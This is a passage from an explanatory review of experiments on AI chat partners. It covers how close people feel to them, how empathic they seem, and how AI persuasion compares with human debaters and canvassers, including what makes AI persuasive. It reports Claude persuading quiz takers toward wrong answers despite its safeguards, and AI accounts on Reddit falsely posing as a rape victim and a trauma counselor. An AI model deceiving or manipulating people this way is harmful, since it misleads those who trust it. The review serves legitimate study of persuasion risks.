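The design also left out much of what makes texting hard. Neither side could ask follow-up questions or react to what the other had just written, so neither had to match the depth of the other's disclosures. A current model might do better than PaLM 2 in a live chat, and so might a person who was actually trying to make a friend.

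### What the label does to closeness

The second study looked only at deep talk. Students read answers from either a human or an AI, and some in each group believed their partner was an AI. Across both groups, labeling the partner as an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The reported averages imply that both kinds of answer scored about 3.7 under the AI label, so the AI's lead disappeared. But the change in the lead between labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). If the label had no effect on the lead, chance would still produce a change at least that large about one time in six. There is good evidence that the AI label makes people feel less close, and weaker evidence that it hurts AI answers more than human ones.

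Closeness still grew by about one point during the chat when students thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 1.2 points when they thought the partner was human. Labeling the partner as an AI lowered closeness by about half a point on a nine-point scale. That drop is larger than we would expect if people automatically respond to machines socially, but smaller than Walther's account of imagined partners would predict.

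Students who believed they had an AI partner wrote answers about 8% shorter, and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues read this as a lack of motivation. People may also have written less because they felt little closeness.

The labelled AI also gave a home town and a university subject, which an AI can't have, and this may have put people off more than the label itself. *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, a study of 401 people by Folk, Yu and Dunn, found that the benefits of talking to a chatbot may shrink when it claims to be too much like a human. The label might do less harm if the AI admitted to being an AI and talked about the user's memories instead of inventing its own.

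### Support and empathy

Folk and colleagues also found that how a partner responds can matter more than whether the partner is a human or a chatbot. In two experiments, 801 people shared good news with a supportive or less supportive partner whom they believed to be either a human or a chatbot. Supportive replies changed how participants felt afterwards, but whether they thought a human had written the replies made no difference.

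In another experiment with 201 people, participants felt more connected after a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than after one with a less supportive human. This shows that being human isn't enough to make up for a lukewarm response, and plenty of real texts are lukewarm, such as a "nice!!" sent three hours after a friend shares news of a new job. The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT beats a typical friend, or even a typical stranger who is making an effort.

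Kleinert and colleagues cite several other studies in which people rated the empathy of written replies. Readers tended to find AI replies more empathic than human ones, particularly when they didn't know which were which. One study, from 2023, compared a chatbot with doctors who had answered patients' questions on a public forum. In another, by Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), outside readers found AI replies more compassionate than those of human experts.

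Those readers were not the people who needed comforting, and a reply that looks compassionate to an observer may not be what the person in trouble wanted to hear. The doctors on the forum may also have been trying to give a stranger a quick, correct answer. Someone willing to write replies as long as a chatbot's would probably have scored better than they did. The ratings are good evidence that AI can write a kind paragraph, which is easier than supporting someone through a bad week.

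Studies disagree about how much an AI label changes people's reactions to a message. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) compared human and AI replies to people's descriptions of emotional situations. According to Kleinert and colleagues, people preferred the AI's replies until they learned that an AI had written them, and then they preferred the human replies. Folk and colleagues found no effect of the label.

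One possible reason is that good news mainly calls for enthusiasm, while a person describing something painful may want to know that whoever is replying understands. Another is that studies may differ in how many of their participants want to talk to an AI. In the experiment by Shi, Fang and colleagues, only people who had asked for an AI rated its support above a human's. If a label puts off only those who wanted a person, its average effect will depend on who signs up. Users of companion apps have already chosen an AI, so the label may put them off much less than it does randomly assigned students in an experiment.

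### Would they text again?

These experiments can measure how people felt about a chat, but not how long they would have chosen to stay in it. Jones and Bergen paid their participants or gave them course credit, and in the 15-minute version nobody could end a game early. Kleinert's students had to spend at least 25 seconds on each of the partner's answers before they could continue. At home, a bored person can put down the phone or reply to someone else.

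The length of people's messages is a rough measure of their interest, which the AI label reduced slightly by that measure. Shi, Fang and colleagues measured interest more directly by asking people what they would choose next time. They found a greater willingness to choose an AI, but people stated this preference straight after a chat and didn't have to act on it later.

It is also unclear whether a single style of texting could both pass as human and build closeness. The persona that passed as human wrote a few words at a time, while the invented students who made people feel close wrote about 40 words per answer, full of feelings and memories. Those students' readers had no reason to suspect an AI. No experiment in this section tested the same AI on both outcomes. A companion app doesn't need to pass as human, because its users know it is an AI, but a scammer using AI to pose as a new friend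 would need it to do both at once.

A first chat can show whether an AI puts people off at the start, and these AIs mostly didn't. Strangers could talk to them for 15 minutes without noticing anything wrong, or feel a bit closer to them even after learning they were AIs. That makes a second conversation likely. Whether people keep coming back depends on things a first chat can't test, such as whether the AI remembers what happened last week and whether its charm wears off. A two-week trial with students, covered in a later section, comes closer to testing these.

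## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

A chatbot that passes as human and makes people feel close to it may still fail to change their minds. To compare how persuasive AI and people are, researchers have both argue for the same positions and randomly assign who talks to whom. Between 2023 and 2026, the human persuaders in these experiments went from online workers with no stake in the result to champion debaters competing for £1,000 bonuses. Over the same period, AI went from about as persuasive as ordinary people to more persuasive than the experts.

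### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Most early studies compared written texts, such as an AI's argument for a policy and a person's. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues set up live debates instead. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they recruited 900 Americans and gave each a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a random side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

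In half of the debates, the researchers also told the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. They instructed GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human without them. Salvi and colleagues put its success rate at 64.4%, which is easy to misread as the share of people who changed their minds. Imagine picking one person who debated this version of GPT-4 and another who debated an ordinary human, both with the same opinion at the start. Which of them ends up agreeing more with their opponent? The figure leaves out ties, which are common enough on a five-point scale. In the remaining pairs, the person who faced GPT-4 agrees more 64.4% of the time, where equally persuasive opponents would give 50%. It follows from the odds of ending up in closer agreement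 with the opponent, which were 81.2% higher against GPT-4:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%.

A simpler analysis put the difference at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal facts, participants tended to end the debate more convinced of the side they had just argued, and this shift away from human opponents accounts for some of the gap. The debate is an unusual test of persuasion because the person GPT-4 had to persuade was arguing the opposite side.

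Without the personal facts, GPT-4 was only slightly more persuasive than humans, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Humans who received the facts did slightly worse than humans who didn't, though that could also be chance, and they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them. GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that it was, which made AI look especially good at using personal data. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error and changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07. GPT-4 with personal facts still beat ordinary humans, but the experiment can't establish that the facts were the reason.

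GPT-4 managed this while writing less than its opponents, with instructions that limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so the length of its arguments can't explain its success. Participants recognized it as an AI about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further toward its side. In the experiments on closeness, by contrast, believing that a partner was an AI put people off. Perhaps people find it less embarrassing to concede a point to a machine, or they may have guessed that the opponent was an AI because its arguments were good.

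The human opponents were fairly weak. They earned nothing extra for convincing anyone, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. Defending an assigned position may not have mattered much, because GPT-4 kept its lead in debates where opponents argued for what they already believed, though there were few of these. On the topics where people's opinions were strongest, GPT-4's lead was not statistically clear.

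Chockkalingam (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of humans and large language models in persona-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in something closer to ordinary conversation. People with an everyday dilemma, such as whether to go vegan, chatted with a human or GPT-4, either of which tried to steer them toward one decision. They found GPT-4 more persuasive and more empathetic. The human persuaders were better at learning new things about the other person, a skill that might matter more in a friendship than in one short chat.

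### A quiz with money on both sides

If human persuaders lost in these experiments because they weren't trying, paying them to win should help. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

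The 708 quiz takers with a partner knew that the partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. Those paired with Claude still picked its answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for those paired with a human. The table shows how this affected the share of questions they got right.

| Quiz takers | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
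| With a human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| With Claude | 82% | 55% |

People who worked alone got 70% right. Claude raised that score more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. Its safeguards didn't stop it from misleading people for money. Its lead over humans was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5). One reason may be that people who already get most questions right have more room to get worse than to get better.

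Even with a bonus at stake, the human persuaders wrote an average of only 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70, so they were a low bar for an AI to beat.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Across all questions, DeepSeek was not reliably more persuasive than humans. It was no better than humans at persuading people of right answers, but it was better at persuading them of wrong ones. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers reused the human persuaders' results from the first experiment instead of recruiting new persuaders.

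AI's advantage also shrank during the quiz. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans on the first question and lost about one point with each further question, while the humans showed no change. That would leave Claude about 4 points ahead by the tenth question. If AI's advantage came from stamina, as some arguments for AI persuasion suggest, the gap should have grown.

Quiz takers seem to have noticed when Claude was wrong. Its influence declined mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Some people remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, so they had probably noticed it was wrong. After that, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who noticed a human's error in the same way went on following that person as often as before. Those who noticed Claude's errors may have known more, but that wouldn't explain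 why there was no similar drop with humans.

This supports Mercier's view that people keep checking whether a speaker is reliable. However, the quiz made checking unusually easy, because Claude was wrong about half the time by design and some quiz takers knew the answers. Someone chatting about housing policy rarely gets such a clear sign that the other side is making things up.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether wording could explain their results. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and persuaded fewer people. In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI used fewer of these words than its human opponents and was still more persuasive, so a confident tone could explain at most part of AI's advantage.

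### Seven studies and no average difference

In 2025 the evidence as a whole still suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for experiments that compared AI directly with humans and reported enough statistics to combine. They found seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons, including the debates with GPT-4 and the quiz with Claude.

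The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If it were 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, AI's lead would be half a point. The margin of error ran from a lead of 0.05 standard deviations for humans to a lead of 0.09 for AI.

The individual results differed a lot, though. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of this variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Clear wins for AI in some experiments and clear losses in others would produce an average near zero.

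The result may partly reflect the age of the models, since five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The format may also matter. Seven comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and two of those seven measured only how persuasive people thought the message was. An earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that talking to an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Human persuaders may gain just as much from a conversation, so this doesn't prove that using single messages favored them.

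Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically but couldn't. When they analyzed the model, the format and the topic separately, none made a significant difference. When they analyzed all three together, conversation appeared to help AI a good deal, but GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 data points can fit patterns that aren't there.

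The search ended on May 22, 2025. The average fairly summarizes how older models compare with ordinary people, mostly in single messages. It doesn't establish how a newer model would do in a live conversation, especially against a professional persuader.

### Champions, canvassers and newer models

Hackenburg and colleagues ran that contest between October 2025 and May 2026, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They released the results in June 2026 and added a long-term follow-up in a revision that November. They tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All except GPT-4o were newer than the models in the quiz. In the three experiments on attitudes, the researchers told every model to persuade people by giving them information, because this had worked best in earlier research.

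Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions at a time with a human or an AI, or had a neutral chat with an AI as a control. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. They could leave after the second turn, but a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Each rating averaged a participant's answers to three questions about the policy.

AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, even though the researchers tried to help the humans do well. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers earned £140 an hour on top of the chance of a prize, and a typical canvasser had already tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations.

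| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Four rounds of competition | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Research and about five practice chats | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Career experience and a week with the issues | 5.9 |

The canvassers were persuasive, moving people 6.9 points more than the neutral chat did. By comparison, the campaign ads that Coppock and colleagues tested moved ratings of presidential candidates by about 1.2 points, though views on a UK policy are probably easier to shift than views on Donald Trump. AI's effect was about 12.8 points, nearly twice the canvassers'.

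Skill seems to help, since the online workers lost to AI by more than any other group. The three expert groups are too close to rank. AI's lead over the canvassers, for example, could plausibly be from 4.3 to 7.5 points, a range that includes its leads over the other two expert groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the average hid a few exceptional persuaders and found no individual who outdid AI. Persuaders within the same group differed surprisingly little. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so individual estimates are rough and a slightly better debater would be hard to spot, though someone who was regularly twice as persuasive as the rest would have been easier to spot.

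In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. AI was still 6.0 points more persuasive than the humans were in these conversations, and the humans did no better in them than when they relied on facts. Reciting facts instead of listening therefore doesn't explain why the humans lost. Tiredness doesn't explain it either, because many persuaders had several conversations in a row and the later ones went as well as the earlier ones.

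### Coaching the debaters

The debaters may have lost partly because they knew how to win over tournament judges but had received no feedback on whether they were changing the minds of strangers online. For the second experiment, 43 of the 56 returned and used a coaching tool that showed them how persuasive their past conversations had been and what AI would have written at important moments. They could also practice against the AI that had beaten them.

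AI still won, by 4.1 points. The fairest comparison is with its 6.0-point lead over the uncoached debaters in the first experiment alone. (The 4.6 in the table comes from the overall comparison.) On that basis, AI's lead shrank by about a third.

It is hard to know how much the coaching helped, because the 13 who did not return may have been the least keen or the least successful, and those who did return had also had more practice. Either way, the debaters matched AI only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and shortened its messages to human length.

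### Donations to Save the Children

People can say they agree with a policy without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and, after a chat, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

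The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6. The difference between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7 pence with a margin of error of about 3.4 either way.

The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but most of the difference in donations came from larger gifts. Among those who donated, the average gift was about 13 pence larger.

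Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. The differences were biggest for making a concrete plan to give and building up from small commitments to larger ones. Yet the researchers had told Claude to use only one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves. They suspect that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on everything, so the ratings are a poor guide to what Claude did.

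The contest was not entirely even. Claude's instructions came from an earlier experiment on what gets people to act. The canvassers' job mostly involves talking to people, which is a different skill from typing to someone who can't see their face, badge or leaflet.

The sums were also tiny. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the researchers overstate this result, since success in collecting fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. AppcoUK's own records show that it raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving up 21 pence of a bonus received a few minutes earlier is a much easier decision. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the stakes were low, and they have no data on larger or regular gifts. The experiment does show that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least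 when it costs them little.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone the same questions again. Among those who answered, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant.

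About four and a half months after their chat, people from the donation experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it away. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The experiment could have missed a small difference between Claude and the canvassers, since the margin of error on that difference was more than 3 pence in each direction.

Other experiments found effects that faded more slowly at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the effect they measured remained at follow-up, which was usually ten months later. The models and issues differed, but both results fit a pattern in which most of the change disappears within weeks and a little lasts for a long time.

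Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't come only from participants answering carelessly or telling researchers what they want to hear. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't cover the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those may have been politeness toward a partner who had made an effort. If so, we can't tell from a rating taken right after the chat whether AI is more persuasive than people or better at getting participants to be polite.

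The researchers also thought that opinion changes produced by AI might fade faster than those produced by human persuaders. AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have given people less chance to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. They found no sign of this. The share of the effect that remained was at least as large for AI as for humans.

Because the effect fades so much, a shift of 13 points would matter a lot the day before a decision but hardly at all ten months before one. None of these experiments tested whether a second or third chat on the same subject restores the effect or adds to it. The quiz gives one reason to doubt that it would, since people grew more resistant to Claude over ten questions, but Claude was deliberately wrong about half of them.

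### How far the lead extends

Linch accepts that AI won these contests but still guesses that, overall, AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. This is partly because Linch sees few signs of such powerful persuasion in the real world, and trusts that impression more than a handful of contrived experiments. Linch is also rating a much broader ability, which includes grabbing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies. A 14-minute chat about a UK policy can't test any of these. Limiting the claim to short text conversations with strangers removes much of the disagreement.

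Even within those limits, the rules of the experiment may have put the humans at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could secretly use a chatbot, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign worker would be able to paste from a file of prepared answers. The researchers acknowledge that these rules may have slowed people down, and they have no data on how the humans would have done without them. Speed matters here because slowing AI down was enough to remove its lead over the coached debaters. Still, allowing prepared answers wouldn't make human persuasion a cheap alternative, because a person choosing which answer to paste is already doing part of the job the way software would.

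The text format could also favor AI. People may do better with a voice, a face and a reputation, especially in a courtroom or a negotiation. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that, in earlier research on political messages, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and that adding skilled listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive. These findings make it less likely that warmth alone would close the gap with AI. But people also talk much faster than they type, and studies of video messages don't measure how a canvasser would do without having to type. None of these experiments compared humans and AI in spoken conversation.

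The people being persuaded were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions, so they might have been unusually open to argument or have learned what to expect. The researchers partly addressed these concerns by showing that AI was ahead in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they checked. In the first two experiments, people assigned to a human were somewhat more likely to quit before giving a final rating, but AI still led when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the missing ratings. The experiments did not include people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger.

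Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, and the AI's lead might also shrink if they did. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That research tested messages rather than conversations, but it fits the debates with GPT-4, in which the AI won even though most people recognized it.

There is no evidence on how AI compares with some kinds of human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues tested no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and their canvassers were a small group from one country. A good salesperson also chooses which customers to pursue and spends weeks on each, so a fair contest would have to be much longer. Evidence is also missing for friends and family. Someone who has watched you fail to quit smoking three times knows which argument not to use, and you have reasons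 to trust them that no stranger can give you in 14 minutes. Nothing in these results suggests that friends and family would lose to AI, though that doesn't mean they would win.

Laboratory rules can also limit how persuasive AI is. Linch points to r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. When OpenAI had people rate arguments written for the forum, GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly had GPT-4o post on the forum itself, where its rate of changing minds put it at the 98th percentile of users. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them may mean little. More importantly, the accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor. No ethics committee would allow such lies in a laboratory experiment, but scammers and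 propagandists can use them without approval.

The forum's users had asked for a debate, but most people haven't. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention the harder part of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot unpaid.

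## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

AI's lead over canvassers and champion debaters could have several causes. AI writes fluently, stays pleasant, adapts to the person it is talking to and has facts about almost everything. A contest with humans can't show which of these matter, because an AI and a debater differ in all of them. Researchers learn more by changing one feature of the AI and seeing whether it becomes less persuasive.

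### Slowing AI down

In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The AI therefore had much higher throughput, the amount of text a partner produces in a given time.

For the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AIs write at the debaters' pace. Delaying the replies was easy. Software held each one back for about 92 seconds, with some random variation. Controlling the length was harder, because models with instructions to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day to make up for earlier misses. The new target length was

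(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose that E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. It then has to aim for (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words in the rest. In the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words per reply.

At this pace, AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (margin of error about ±1.7), down from 4.1 at full speed. People talked to the slowed AI for as many turns as to the fast one, so boredom doesn't explain the drop.

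The slowed AI was still fluent and patient, and it still had all its knowledge. If those qualities were enough to beat a debater, it should have kept some of its lead instead of tying. The tie even slightly overstates how well it did, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' only 4.7, so it sent about a third more messages. But the experiment reduced speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered. A longer reply also has room for more examples and reassurance as well as more facts.

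People's ratings of their partner suggest that the short replies mainly lacked information. On a 100-point scale, slowing AI down lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by 11.8 points each. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much, and the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. As in the donation experiment, though, the ratings may partly reflect whether people felt convinced.

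### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because its long, quick replies let it make more fact-checkable claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

To test the idea more widely, they compared 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of AI. Conditions with a higher claim density were more persuasive, and claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as close among the human groups alone and among the AIs alone. The researchers used a logarithmic scale for claim density, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each extra claim appears to add less than the one before.

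This is a correlation across only 13 averages. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make 10 claims or 30, and the conditions with the most claims also differed in other ways. A persuader who knows many facts may also choose better ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes length a less likely explanation.

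The coached debaters don't fit the pattern well. Coaching raised their number of claims by 54%, or about 1.6, but they still made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims more carefully.

Even if claims are the cause, they could work in different ways. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility would resemble Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, in which nine weak arguments swayed students with nothing at stake. AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Either learning or being impressed by a long list could produce that difference.

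### Nineteen models and eight strategies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study published in *Science* in 2025, varied several features of AI by random assignment. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The table shows how many points each change added to the AI's effect on opinions.

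| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
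| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

According to the study's summary, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These numbers sound larger than the changes in points because they are percentages of the AI's existing effect. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, which is 27% more.

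That instruction was one of eight that the researchers randomly assigned. Others told the model to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences and listen without judging. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence than a correlation that information persuades people. It doesn't prove that making more claims makes a model more persuasive, since an instruction to use evidence may also change the quality of the arguments.

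Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in the AI's effect, and for 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. The link was strong, though weaker than the one Hackenburg and colleagues later found across far fewer conditions.

The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round made no clear difference. The other method used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the reader's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 drafts at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Burtell and Woodside had listed being able to choose among many drafts as one of AI's advantages over people. This method made a Llama model small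 enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

As predicted, training a model on earlier conversations made it more persuasive, but only by a couple of points at most. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the best model, instruction, training and personal data would move people by 15.9 points on average, and would move people who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

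### Taking the facts away

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them information, it should persuade poorly when it gives none. The clearest test of this used conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could change almost no one's belief in these theories, because they thought people held them for emotional or social reasons.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 conspiracy believers described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A standard rebuttal may fail because people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's evidence point by point.

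In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) looked for the cause by repeating the conversations with 1,290 people and removing one element at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. That version still stated its disagreement but relied mostly on analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11.

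Nothing else the researchers changed clearly weakened the effect. Belief fell by 11.9 points when they presented the chat as a debate and by 11.6 when they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. In a second experiment with 903 people and a newer model, a single message tailored to the person's theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

The AI also did well when it kept its replies short. The brief version wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and belief fell by 13.8 points. This is compatible with the finding that slowing AI down made it less persuasive, because the experiment on conspiracies could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, and slowing AI down had reduced its effect by just 4.2 points. The brief AI also still made about 18 claims per conversation, compared with the slowed AI's 12.

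Facts and reasoning therefore seem necessary for a large effect on conspiracy beliefs, although the instruction that removed them also removed sources and precise detail, and any of these could matter. More facts may not always be better. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave may only need to hear that it hung from a horizontal rod. A person weighing up a housing policy usually has no single piece of evidence to rebut, so a longer list of facts may be more persuasive.

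### Personal tailoring

There is so far only weak evidence for the common worry that AI will persuade people by building a profile of each person and exploiting it. In the levers study, the researchers gave models people's starting opinions and the reasons behind them, and in some versions their age, politics and other personal details. They also trained some of the models on such data. None of these methods added more than one point. These estimates are precise and come from a very large sample, so they deserve more weight than the result from the debates with GPT-4, where the apparent benefit of personal facts was no longer statistically significant after a correction.

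Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring. Neither customized messages nor longer conversations worked better than one basic argument, according to *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026). The finding on conversations conflicts with the levers study, where chatting with AI was clearly more persuasive than reading a message it wrote. The levers study was much larger, so it was more likely to detect a modest difference.

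These experiments measure only the effect of giving the AI a profile before the chat begins. Even without a profile, a chatbot can adapt to what someone types. If a man writes that he opposes a new tram line because it would close his street for two years, the AI can answer that objection without knowing his age or how he votes. Most of the benefit of tailoring may come from knowing which argument he cares about. A companion app that has talked to him every night for a year might know much more about him than any of these models did, but none of these experiments tested such an app.

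Obvious tailoring can even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, and a chatbot then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts' view. For some people, it said it would use their background to explain things and drew analogies with their job or hobby. The version without this tailoring was more persuasive. Perhaps people saw little reason for a chatbot to explain flood defenses through such analogies.

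### Warmth and trust

The same experiment tested a warm version of the chatbot that greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis. This also made it less persuasive. Warmth and tailoring together did better than either alone, but no better than the plain version. Stock praise and emojis are a crude kind of warmth, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that responds kindly to something a person has confided.

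In *Just the Facts*, an AI instructed to inform people did far less to build rapport than the standard one, yet it lowered belief in conspiracies by about as much. When the researchers compared conversations, belief fell more where the AI used more evidence and sources, while rapport and storytelling made no clear difference.

Warmth may still matter for getting people to talk at all. All the participants in these studies were paid to have the conversation, so the AI needed less charm to engage them than it would at home. In the experiment on everyday dilemmas such as going vegan, the AI was both more pleasant and more informative than the human persuaders. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), it wrote eight sentences to a human's two, agreed with people more often and gave practical help such as naming vegan brands. The experiment can't show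 which of these differences convinced people.

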